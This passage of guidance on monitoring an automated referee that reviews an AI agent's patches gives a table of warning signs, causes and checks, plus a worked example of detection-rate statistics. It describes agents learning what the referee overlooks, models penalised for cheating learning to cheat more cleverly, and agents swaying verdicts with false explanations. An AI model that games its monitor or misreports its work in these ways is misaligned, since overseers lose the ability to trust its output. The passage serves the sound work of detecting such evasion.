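A referee that passed its first test can get worse later, and a fall in alarms may look like an improvement in the agent. This is especially misleading if the team uses the referee's verdicts to train the agent. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. The team should watch for these signs:

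| Sign | Possible cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The referee catches fewer planted faults | Its model or settings have changed | Repeat the old test with the old settings |
| It catches the old planted faults but misses new ones | Someone has tuned it to the test, or the agent's work has changed | Replace part of the test set |
| Alarms fall after the agent trains on its verdicts | The agent has improved, or has learned what the referee overlooks | Compare with faults found by customers and by a check not used in training |
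| The verdict changes when only the agent's explanation does | The referee is judging the explanation instead of the patch | Submit the same patch with a true account and a false one |
| Customers find serious faults first | The referee's evidence no longer covers current work | Add those faults to the test set |
| Managers overrule most alarms without investigating | The referee has lost its authority in practice | Require a written finding for each alarm |

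A small fall in the detection rate may be due to chance. If the referee caught 42 of 50 planted faults in January and 38 in February, the difference is about one standard error. A fall to 33 would be just over two standard errors, which is enough to justify a larger test.

If the larger test confirms the fall, the team should stop relying on the referee and review every harness approved since it last passed. The team should start with the oldest one, because later versions may have inherited whatever the oldest one let through.
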